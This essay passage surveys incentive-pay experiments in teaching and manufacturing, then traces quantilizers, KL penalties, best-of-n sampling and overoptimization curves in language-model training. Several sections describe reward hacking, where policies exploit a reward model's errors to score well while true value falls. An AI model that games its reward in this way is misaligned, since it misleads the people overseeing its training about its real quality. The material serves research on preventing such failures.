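A larger experiment in India had a better result. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government-run rural primary schools in Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher earned a bonus based on how much their own pupils improved in maths and language. In another 100, all the teachers in a school earned the same bonus, based on the school's average improvement. The remaining 100 had no bonus. Bonuses were 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement above a threshold of 5 points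 in the first year, and averaged about 3 percent of annual salary.

The formula counted every pupil's progress, so teachers had little reason to concentrate on those near a pass mark. Outside teams ran the tests and checked the pupils' identities. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, although neither subject counted towards the bonuses. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies.

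Muralidharan and Sundararaman checked whether teachers had merely coached pupils for the test. Pupils improved about as much on new questions as on repeated ones, and about as much on questions that put a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form as on standard textbook exercises. As in Kenya, teachers were absent as often as before. They reported giving more practice tests and extra classes, and the pupils of teachers who reported this tended to improve more.

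This is good evidence that paying for maths and language did not harm other school subjects. It is weaker evidence about curiosity or independent thinking, which the tests were not designed to measure. It also counts against the extreme case in Holmström and Milgrom's article, where even a tiny bonus draws all effort away from the unrewarded task. If Indian teachers had regarded an hour of maths and an hour of science as perfect substitutes, science scores should have fallen sharply.

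### Why unrewarded work can improve

The theory allows unrewarded subjects to improve too when tasks are complements. In the Indian data, once Muralidharan and Sundararaman controlled for how much a pupil had improved in maths and language, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to science and social studies. This suggests fairly clearly that children who could read better learned more from their other lessons. Teachers seem not to have done anything special for the unrewarded subjects.

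In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, this effect raises $B_1$ because it makes tested work more valuable. It doesn't require the cross-partial $C_{12}$ to be negative, since the benefit comes through the pupils' learning and not through the teacher's cost function. In the earlier worked example with a noiseless test, the best rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 if each unit of tested work also added 0.2 units of untested learning. An employer can therefore have good reason to strengthen the incentive on a measure that misses part of what they value, if the measured work helps to produce the missing part.

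Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest two other reasons why bonuses might do little harm in India. A national study had found that a quarter of primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching, so there was less useful teaching for a bonus to displace. Exams are also so central to Indian schooling that preparing for them may not differ much from ordinary good teaching.

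Low effort can't be the whole explanation, because Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often, yet their pupils showed no clear gain on the unrewarded exam. Glewwe and colleagues point out that the Kenyan prizes were explicitly temporary and depended on the whole school's results, which may have encouraged easy ways of raising scores. But school-wide bonuses also raised scores in India, so group rewards don't by themselves explain the difference. The programmes differed in too many other ways, including the tests and the teachers' training, for anyone to isolate the cause.

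### Hidden inspections in Chinese factories

Factories provide clearer evidence that effort shifts. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and satellite navigation accessories. Managers recorded each worker's output but inspected at most 5 percent of the goods and did not record who made the faulty ones. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and traced each defect to a worker.

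After a baseline period, each worker spent one round, usually a day, with a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and another round with only a letter encouraging hard work. Half of the workers had the bonus round first. In one session, the average bonus was 25 yuan on top of normal daily pay of 60 to 65 yuan, so the incentive was much stronger than those in Kenya and India.

Workers produced about 16 percent more with the bonus than with the letter, and by the researchers' main estimate their defect rate was 72 percent higher. The direction of the change in defects is more reliable than its size. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate in order to take logarithms, which can make percentage changes hard to interpret. They report that the size of this number did not matter and that using the defect rate without logarithms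 gave qualitatively the same results. The average defect rate was 0.9 percent at baseline, 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus.

The effects depended heavily on how the factory normally paid people:

| Normal pay | Change in output with letter | Change in output with bonus | Change in defect rate with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | +21% | +50% | +97% |
| Piece rate | +1%, not significant | +5% | Not significant |

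In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise report a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage. They argue that people on piece rates already work near their limit, so a further bonus changes little. In the same model, though, piece rates lead workers to give up some quality for quantity before any experiment begins. The factories made different products, so comparing their usual defect rates would not show whether this had happened.

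Hong and colleagues report that output still rose after they subtracted the defects. Suppose workers normally make 100 units an hour, one of them defective. If output rises by 16 percent and the defect rate by 72 percent, they make 116 units, about two of them defective. The firm gets 16 more units for one more defect, less the cost of the bonus. That is probably a good trade if the defect is a badly folded instruction sheet, but it may be a terrible one if the defect is a loose circuit in a burglar alarm. The experiment shows that effort shifted and quality suffered somewhat, but not whether the firms lost money.

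The letter's effect may be the more useful finding for an employer. The letter raised output by about 9 percent on average, at almost no cost and without a detectable rise in the defect rate. The gain lasted for the whole round and was about the same whether workers received the letter before or after the bonus. A single day is too short to tell whether workers would keep responding to repeated letters.

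### Clinics, windscreens and quality that someone can see

Most earlier field studies had found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think this is because someone could observe it. An employee who expects to keep the job has a reason to work carefully if the boss is likely to notice, even when the contract doesn't mention careful work. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, a bonus for quantity had no detectable effect on quality in tasks where managers could observe it.

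Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports on time. The referees became much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not fall. Their anonymous comments to the authors became slightly shorter.

Visibility may also matter in medicine. Performance pay had little effect in hospitals certified by Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. One suggested reason is that these hospitals already had to publish measures of their quality. According to Hong and colleagues' review, Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal found in 2010 that performance pay had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded measures of care in American health maintenance organizations. This is weak evidence against the multitask theory, because an incentive that doesn't change the rewarded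 work gives no reason to expect other work to suffer.

In 1999, Quebec weakened doctors' incentive to provide more services by letting those paid a fee for each service choose a fixed daily payment with smaller fees. Dumont and colleagues found in 2008 that doctors who switched provided fewer services and spent longer on each one. This suggests that weakening an incentive shifts effort back toward work it did not reward, as the theory predicts. But the doctors chose whether to switch, and longer appointments are not necessarily better care, so the study does not prove that patients benefited.

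An employer that can trace poor work to the person who did it may not need to weaken the incentive. *Multitasking at work*, a 2017 review of the evidence from IZA World of Labor, describes a company that began paying its windscreen installers for each windscreen they fitted. Productivity rose by over 40 percent within a year, but quality fell. Hong and colleagues note that the installers had to refit faulty windscreens at their own expense. The company could charge installers for bad work as well as pay them for fast work, which is the remedy Feltham and Xie's model suggests when a second measure is available.

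In one experiment, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues even found that workers did better-quality work for a piece rate than for a flat wage. The blog post *Piece Rates and Multitasking* (Organizations and Markets, 2015) suggests a possible reason. Workers often don't know how well an employer can check their work, and they may take a piece rate as a sign that the employer can check it well. If so, the effect should fade once workers learn that nobody is checking.

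### Testing whether weak pay is best

None of these experiments varied the strength of an incentive enough to find the best strength. The two teacher experiments compared a small reward with none. For the Indian experiment, Muralidharan and Sundararaman speculatively estimate that the pupils' extra lifetime earnings were worth at least 16 times what the programme cost, including the tests, which would mean that the teachers received only a few percent of the value of the gains. That share would correspond to a $b$ far below the 0.29 or 0.5 in the earlier worked example. The experiment shows that a very weak incentive did better than a fixed wage, but a strong one might still have done harm. Muralidharan and Sundararaman leave the best size of bonus open.

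Their comparison of individual and school-wide bonuses comes closer to testing the effect of incentive strength. In a school with three teachers, a teacher who raises their own class's scores raises the school average by only about a third as much, so the school-wide bonus is a weaker incentive. After two years, the gain in scores was 0.28 standard deviations with individual bonuses and 0.15 with school-wide ones, a difference significant at the 10 percent level. Schools with individual bonuses also did better on the other outcomes, though not always significantly. The stronger incentive did better in this comparison, but both were weak, and the two schemes also differed in how much they encouraged teachers to help each other.

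A direct test would randomly assign workers to several rates of incentive pay, including zero, and adjust their salaries so that expected total pay was the same at each rate. Otherwise, workers might work harder out of gratitude for higher pay, and an employer could mistake this for the effect of a stronger incentive. The researchers would have to measure the unrewarded work without the workers' knowledge, as in the Chinese factories, and put a money value on both the rewarded and unrewarded work. They would also have to give workers time to learn how to exploit the measure, since the Kenyan teachers responded more strongly in the second year than in the first. Repeating the test in jobs where the tasks compete less would show whether the best rate rises, as Holmström and Milgrom predict.

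Such a test would need a large sample, because the differences could be small. In the worked example with a noiseless test, the best rate beat a fixed wage by only about 8 percent, and full-strength pay did no better than the fixed wage. A researcher who compared only full-strength pay with a fixed wage would find no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the strength of the incentive didn't matter.

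## 2016 to 2020: quantilizers and KL penalties

Two ways of limiting optimization entered machine learning at about the same time. Quantilizers came from researchers worried about AI systems far more capable than any that existed, and KL penalties came from researchers who wanted a neural network to write better tunes.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system whose only task is to make money on the stock market. The most profitable plan might also crash the market, and the system would have no reason to avoid it.

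Taylor's idea is to stop looking for the most profitable plan. The designer starts from a reference policy, such as the things a human trader might do, weighted by how likely the trader is to do them. The system ranks these actions by the proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of them at random, with the same relative weights as before. Taylor called this a quantilizer. In symbols,

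$$\pi_q(x) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with a small adjustment when an output straddles the boundary. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer just imitates the reference policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

No output becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, and the safety guarantee follows directly. Let $c(x)$ be the harm an output does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

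$$\sum_x \pi_q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,c(x)$$

The expected harm is at most 10 times the reference policy's when $q = 0.1$, and at most 100 times when $q = 0.01$. If one in a million of the trader's usual actions would crash the market, then at most one in ten thousand of the actions of a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would crash it, even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous.

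Taylor also proved that nothing else does better under the same guarantee. For the bound to hold whatever the harm turns out to be, no output can become more than $1/q$ times as likely, because all the harm might come from that one output. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward within this limit by raising the probability of the highest-scoring output to the limit, then doing the same with the next one until the probability runs out.

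MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of "satisficing", or settling for a good enough option. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon was interested in people who lack the information and computing power to find the best option. Taylor's quantilizer might be able to find the option that scores highest on its proxy, but it avoids maximizing that score because the proxy may rank options incorrectly.

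Plain satisficing allows an agent to build a maximizer, since that is one effective way to get a good-enough result. A quantilizer mostly avoids this problem. If the reference policy would build a maximizer one time in a billion, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would do so at most one time in ten million.

### Where the guarantee runs out

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It then asks where to find a trustworthy heap of actions. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but if one human action in a hundred is harmful, the bound at $q = 0.01$ allows a quantilizer to do harm every time.

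MIRI's announcement lists two more weaknesses. The first arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose the reference policy's expected benefit and expected harm are both 100, so its net expected value is zero. At $q = 0.1$ the bound allows an expected harm of 1,000, with no guarantee that the benefit will grow as much.

The second is repetition. If a system quantilizes each of ten decisions separately at $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of ten actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as before. This matters when actions that are harmless alone are dangerous in combination, as when a long series of small trades corners a market. If the harm of a sequence is just the sum of the harms of its actions, the factor of 10 applies to each action and so to the total. Quantilizing whole plans avoids the problem, but the system must then generate a great many plans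 to compare.

The designer must also choose $q$. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied quantilizing agents whose reward signal might be false. It left open the question of when an agent could set its own threshold as it learned about its environment.

### Music and molecules

The KL penalty started with a more immediate problem. Networks that learn from existing melodies to predict the next note tend to produce tunes that wander without a theme and repeat the same note too often. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) began with such a network, wrote some rules of music theory into a reward, and used reinforcement learning to make the melodies follow them.

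The rules were obviously incomplete, since no one can write down a formula for a beautiful tune. A network trained only to satisfy them could forget what it had learned from real music. So the researchers kept a frozen copy of the original network and charged the new one for diverging from it. In the notation used here, they maximized

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

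where $r$ is the proxy reward. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than those of the original network. The method also worked for generating drug-like molecules, where the original network often produced strings of symbols that did not describe a possible molecule.

Flaws in the reward were among the reasons for the penalty from the beginning. Jaques and colleagues wanted to combine the data and the reward without treating either as a perfect measure of success, because "often the hand-crafted rewards cannot be fully trusted". They also wanted to preserve what the network had learned from data and keep its outputs varied.

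The variety comes from a part of the penalty that is easy to overlook. Written out, the penalty subtracts $\beta$ times

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(x) \;-\; \Big(-\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\pi(x)\Big)$$

The first term penalizes the policy for outputs that were unlikely under the reference. The second, in brackets, rewards the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its outputs are. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version without the second term. Its optimal policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, so it is poorly suited to composing music.

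### From tunes to human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to language models trained on human judgments. They used a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and trained the reward model on labelers' choices of the best of four possible continuations of a text. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each output's score. The average of this term over the model's outputs is the KL penalty.

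They state three purposes for this term. First, it rewards entropy. Second, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, because the reward model had learned from outputs of the original model and its scores for very different texts could be wildly wrong. Third, it keeps the text coherent and on topic in tasks where the model continued a book passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and labelers judged the style.

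The third purpose differs in that the researchers knew the reward left out coherence, and they used closeness to the reference policy as a substitute for measuring it. This works only because the reference policy already writes coherently, so the penalty would not help with a quality that the reference policy lacked.

The method did well on style. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86 percent of the time. In summarization, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labelers seem to have used it as a quick check of accuracy. A penalty for distance from the original model limits how far the policy goes to satisfy the labelers' preferences, but it can't correct a mistaken preference.

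Ziegler and colleagues could fix $\beta$ for a whole run, but runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances. So in some experiments they instead chose a distance, such as 8 nats, and adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach it. At each step, the program raised $\beta$ by up to 2 percent if the policy was too far away and lowered it by up to 2 percent if it was too close.

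They also tried to make the reward model valid over a wider range of outputs. In some runs they collected new human judgments as the policy changed and retrained the reward model on them. Labelers comparing summaries of Reddit posts preferred the policy trained this way 71 percent of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on judgments of the original model's outputs. Retraining aims to correct the flaw in the measure, while the penalty only limits the harm the flaw causes, and the two can be used together.

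A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the penalty to larger models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They again cited entropy and the reward model's valid range as reasons for it, but no longer cited coherence, presumably because labelers now judged the whole summary's quality. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 percent. These results are strong evidence for training on human preferences, but they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

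None of these researchers mentions principal-agent theory when explaining the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues credit Jaques and colleagues, who credit control theory, particularly work from 2007 to 2012 by Emanuel Todorov, Bert Kappen, Konrad Rawlik and others on agents that seek reward while staying near a prior policy. MIRI's announcement of the quantilizer doesn't mention principal-agent theory either. Both methods seem to have arisen independently of the 25 years of work economists had already done on weak incentives.

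### Solving the penalized problem

The policy that maximizes $J$ has a simple form, and one can find it without calculus. Define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\ln Z$$

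Now put this expression for $r$ into $J$. The reference policy cancels, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same short proof and notes that it was already familiar from research on control and on variational inference, a way of approximating probability distributions.

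The solution is easiest to understand through the odds between two outputs:

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\; e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$$

Each extra unit of proxy reward multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. In the earlier example, where plain and flattering responses began equally likely, the best policy flatters nine times in ten if the reward model scores flattery higher by $\beta\ln 9$, or about $2.2\beta$.

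Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes nothing, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ means little without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by normalizing their reward model to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs.

### A Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the initial belief about which text is right. The factor $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence in favour of each text, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the belief after taking that evidence into account. Training adjusts the network to bring its outputs as close as possible to the posterior.

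On this reading, $\beta$ represents how seriously to take the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to taking the reward as close to absolute truth.

Korbak and colleagues use this to argue that the penalty does more than limit optimization. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Someone who asks for ten stories, for example, wants ten different ones. As evidence of the problem, Korbak and colleagues cite repetitive or less fluent output from earlier systems for translation, story-writing and dialogue. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for tasks such as translation, where one might want only the single best answer, because it lets a developer measure the model's uncertainty and because a model's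 single most likely output is often poor.

So there are at least two separate arguments for the penalty. The first concerns variety and would hold even if the reward were perfect. The second concerns the reward model's errors, and only this one resembles the economists' problem of a flawed measure. The Bayesian reading helps much more with the first argument. It treats the reward model's scores as evidence, so if the highest scores go to bad texts, updating on them makes the policy worse. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models have such errors, and that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

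### Three kinds of answer

Suppose a model's answers to a question fall into three groups. Under the reference policy, 89.9 percent are ordinary, 10 percent are good, and 0.1 percent are exploits, which are bad answers that the reward model overrates. The proxy reward matches the true value for ordinary answers (0) and good answers (1), but it is 2 for exploits, whose true value is −5.

| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy | True value | KL (nats) |
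|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 76.3% | 23.1% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 53.1% | 43.7% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.25$ | 9.6% | 58.5% | 31.9% | 1.22 | −1.01 | 2.66 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.0% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 | −4.97 | 6.86 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 10.1\%$ | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.01 | 0.94 | 2.29 |
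| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1\%$ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | −5.00 | 6.91 |

As the penalty weakens, the true value rises, peaks at about 0.28 when $\beta$ is near 0.52, and then collapses. When $\beta$ is below about 0.35, the policy is worse than the untrained reference. The mean proxy reward increases throughout, so a developer watching only that number would see steady progress. This is a small example of overoptimization, though the size and timing of the collapse depend on numbers chosen for illustration.

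The quantilizer with $q = 10.1$ percent keeps exactly the good answers and the exploits, and reaches a true value of 0.94. With any $q$ between about 0.8 and 34 percent, the quantilizer does better than the penalized policy at any $\beta$. Below 0.6 percent, exploits make up so much of what is left that the true value is negative.

### Why they differ at the same distance

The quantilizer is very useful, and its KL divergence from the reference is 2.29 nats. A penalized policy reaches the same divergence at a $\beta$ of about 0.27, but it does harm there, with a true value of −0.68.

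At the same divergence, the quantilizer makes good answers and exploits 9.9 times as likely as before, so there is still one exploit for every hundred good answers. The penalized policy makes good answers 6 times as likely and exploits 259 times as likely, because an exploit scores one point more than a good answer and each extra point multiplies an output's probability by a further $e^{1/\beta}$. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare output becomes far more likely. A policy 2.29 nats from this reference could give exploits as much as 43 percent of the time. The quantilizer limits how much more likely each output can become, which keeps exploits below 1 percent.

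No policy at that distance gets more proxy reward than the penalized one, which averages 1.13 against the quantilizer's 1.01. If the proxy were right, and the exploits were really brilliant answers worth 2, the penalized policy would be better. The quantilizer would miss most of the benefit because it doesn't favour the best answers over the merely good ones.

The difference comes more from the shape of the reward than from the penalty. Korbak and colleagues discuss a target distribution for a chatbot that must never curse. It gives curses zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. A quantilizer does the same with outputs below its threshold, so it is also a Bayesian update, conditioned on the output being in the top fraction $q$. If a developer caps the proxy reward at 1 in this example, exploits score no higher than good answers, and the penalized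 policy approaches the quantilizer with $q = 10.1$ percent as $\beta$ falls towards zero.

In a published example, the quantilizer's advantage over a KL penalty is much smaller. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers three outputs with reference probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent. People would accept them at rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while the flawed reward gives 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third output scores slightly higher than the first. As the penalty approaches zero, the policy comes to produce only the third output, and acceptability falls from 0.743 under the reference to 0.4. But the formula implies that a well-chosen penalty raises acceptability to about 0.86, and a quantilizer that keeps the top 51 percent reaches only 0.88. When an exploit scores barely higher than a good answer, a moderate penalty keeps the exploit rare. The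 quantilizer's large advantage in the earlier three-answer example comes from an exploit that scores far higher than anything else.

### What a designer has to know

A quantilizer uses only the ranking of outputs. If the exploits in the three-answer example scored 5 instead of 2, the quantilizer wouldn't change, but the policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would exploit 93 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. To set $\beta$ safely, a designer needs some idea of how much the reward model might overrate an output in the worst case. That is hard to know in advance because the worst errors are usually ones nobody has seen.

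A designer can set $q$ knowing only roughly the proxy's average error under the reference policy, $k$. The quantilizer's true value is at least its mean proxy reward minus $k/q$, so the designer can pick the $q$ with the best guarantee. In the three-answer example, the proxy is off by 7 on one answer in a thousand, so $k = 0.007$, and the best guarantee comes at $q = 10.1$ percent. Any estimate of $k$ between 0.001 and 0.102 leads to the same choice.

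Estimating $k$ still takes work. A tester who read 1,000 answers from the reference policy would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no exploit, and might then conclude that the proxy was perfect and that $q$ could be tiny. Assuming some error would be safer, even when the tests find none.

The KL penalty owes much of its success to practical advantages. It is a term in the reward during training, and the finished model then answers in one attempt. Training with the penalty also rewards real differences in quality among the top answers. The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that those differences can't be trusted, which may be too pessimistic for a good reward model.

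### Quantilizers in 2026

As of 2026, AI developers have not generally adopted quantilizers, which remain mainly a tool for theory. One reason is that getting an answer from the top 1 percent requires generating about a hundred answers. The blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* judges this to be a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. The KL penalty, by contrast, became a standard part of training on human feedback.

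However, best-of-$n$ sampling, a close relative of the quantilizer, is widely used. An answer can win only if it is among the $n$ drawn, so no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Best-of-$n$ therefore has the quantilizer's guarantee at $q = 1/n$, whether or not its users intend this. In the three-answer example, the best of 10 has a true value of 0.60, and the value peaks at about 0.78 for $n$ between 25 and 30. Beyond about 180 draws, an exploit turns up so often that the true value is negative.

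The guarantee therefore weakens as $n$ grows. Sriraman and Block (2026) describe best-of-$n$ as widely used despite recent theory that it is statistically suboptimal and vulnerable to reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses).

"Soft" best-of-$n$ is a milder version of best-of-$n$ that draws $n$ answers and chooses among them at random, giving higher-scoring answers higher probability. With many draws it approximates the penalized policy $\pi^*$, but the cap of $n$ still applies, so it combines both kinds of restraint. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this kind of hedging on small language models. In one artificial set-up, the proxy disagreed with the true reward only on the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses. The best hedging scheme still earned 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached about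 50.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Without selection, the model completed its task safely 43.8 percent of the time. With 75 candidate actions, some soft settings raised that rate by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain.

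## 2022 to 2026: when to stop, and how strong the penalty should be

A KL penalty keeps a policy near its reference, but a developer still has to decide how near. By 2022 researchers had often seen a policy get worse after too much training on a reward model. They had rarely measured when this happened, because measuring it required many human judgments. Gao and colleagues used their "gold" reward model in place of those judgments.

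### The curve of gold reward

They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Two simple curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - c\ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. The constant $a$ controls the early improvement and $c$ the later damage, and both differ between best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning (RL). Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the best-of-$n$ formula also predicted results they had not yet seen. They chose it using results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

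The gain peaks at $d = a/2c$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/c-1}$ for RL. The formulas also imply how much of the peak gain a developer keeps after stopping too early or too late:

| KL divergence at the stop | Best-of-$n$ | RL |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the ideal | 75% | 85% |
| Half the ideal | 91% | 95% |
| Double the ideal | 83% | 92% |
| Four times the ideal | 0% | 61% |

So a developer doesn't have to find the peak exactly, and it is better to stop too early than too late. But even locating the peak roughly is hard, because measuring this curve during ordinary training requires paying for fresh human judgments.

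Larger reward models reduced the damage. More training data also helped, although reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the reward model may score a rambling answer highly. Retraining it on the policy's current outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues had done, should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance in $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $c\,d\ln k$ to the gold reward. At the distance where gold reward peaked in single-round RL, two rounds would raise the gain by 69 percent, but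 Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

The rise and fall itself has held up well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes with seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The RL formula fitted the win rates, but a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ form, fitted about equally well. With weak penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

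### In what sense a penalty is early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their RL experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but its gold score did not measurably improve. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence and settled at different points on it. A developer could get the same gold reward without a penalty by stopping training at the right moment.

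The higher proxy score is what the theory predicts, but in this experiment the extra proxy reward was apparently all error.

In one idealized case the equivalence between penalty and early stopping is exact. Suppose each training step multiplies every output's probability by $e^{\eta r(x)}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\eta$ a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After $t$ steps the policy is

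$$\pi_t(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\eta t\, r(x)}$$

which is the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/(\eta t)$. With $\eta = 0.01$, stopping after 100 steps gives the same model as training to the end with $\beta = 1$. Stopping after 200 steps corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$. Real training follows this path only loosely, because each change to the network's weights affects many outputs at once.

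Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend heavily on training settings, and later evidence suggests the warning was justified. Even their "unpenalized" runs were somewhat restrained, because the training algorithm, PPO, limits how far the policy can move in one update.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models to follow instructions, with and without a KL penalty, and stopped all the runs early. Adding the penalty raised the share of answers that beat a reference answer from 12.8 to 16.9 percent for the smallest model, from 21.7 to 27.6 percent for the middle one and from 44.2 to 52.8 percent for the largest. They tuned the penalty separately for each model, and stopped runs based on win rate in training, which may have been a poor guide to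 when the unpenalized runs should end. The results are still evidence that early stopping and a KL penalty are not interchangeable, since adding the penalty helped even when runs were stopped early.

They also found that policies at the same divergence can have quite different gold rewards. In a summarization task with a gold reward model, they periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. A model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent under a fixed reference policy, and no penalty strength with a fixed reference matched it. In theory, $i$ rounds at strength $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/i$, so the improvement must come from the path training takes. One of the four models they tested did not improve.

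Ackermann and colleagues think that long rounds steer training away from sharp peaks, where a slight change to the model would lose a lot of proxy reward, and that such peaks are often mistakes in the reward model. They replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which penalizes sharpness directly. In the instruction task, this did better than the KL penalty for all three models, reaching 59.2 percent for the largest.

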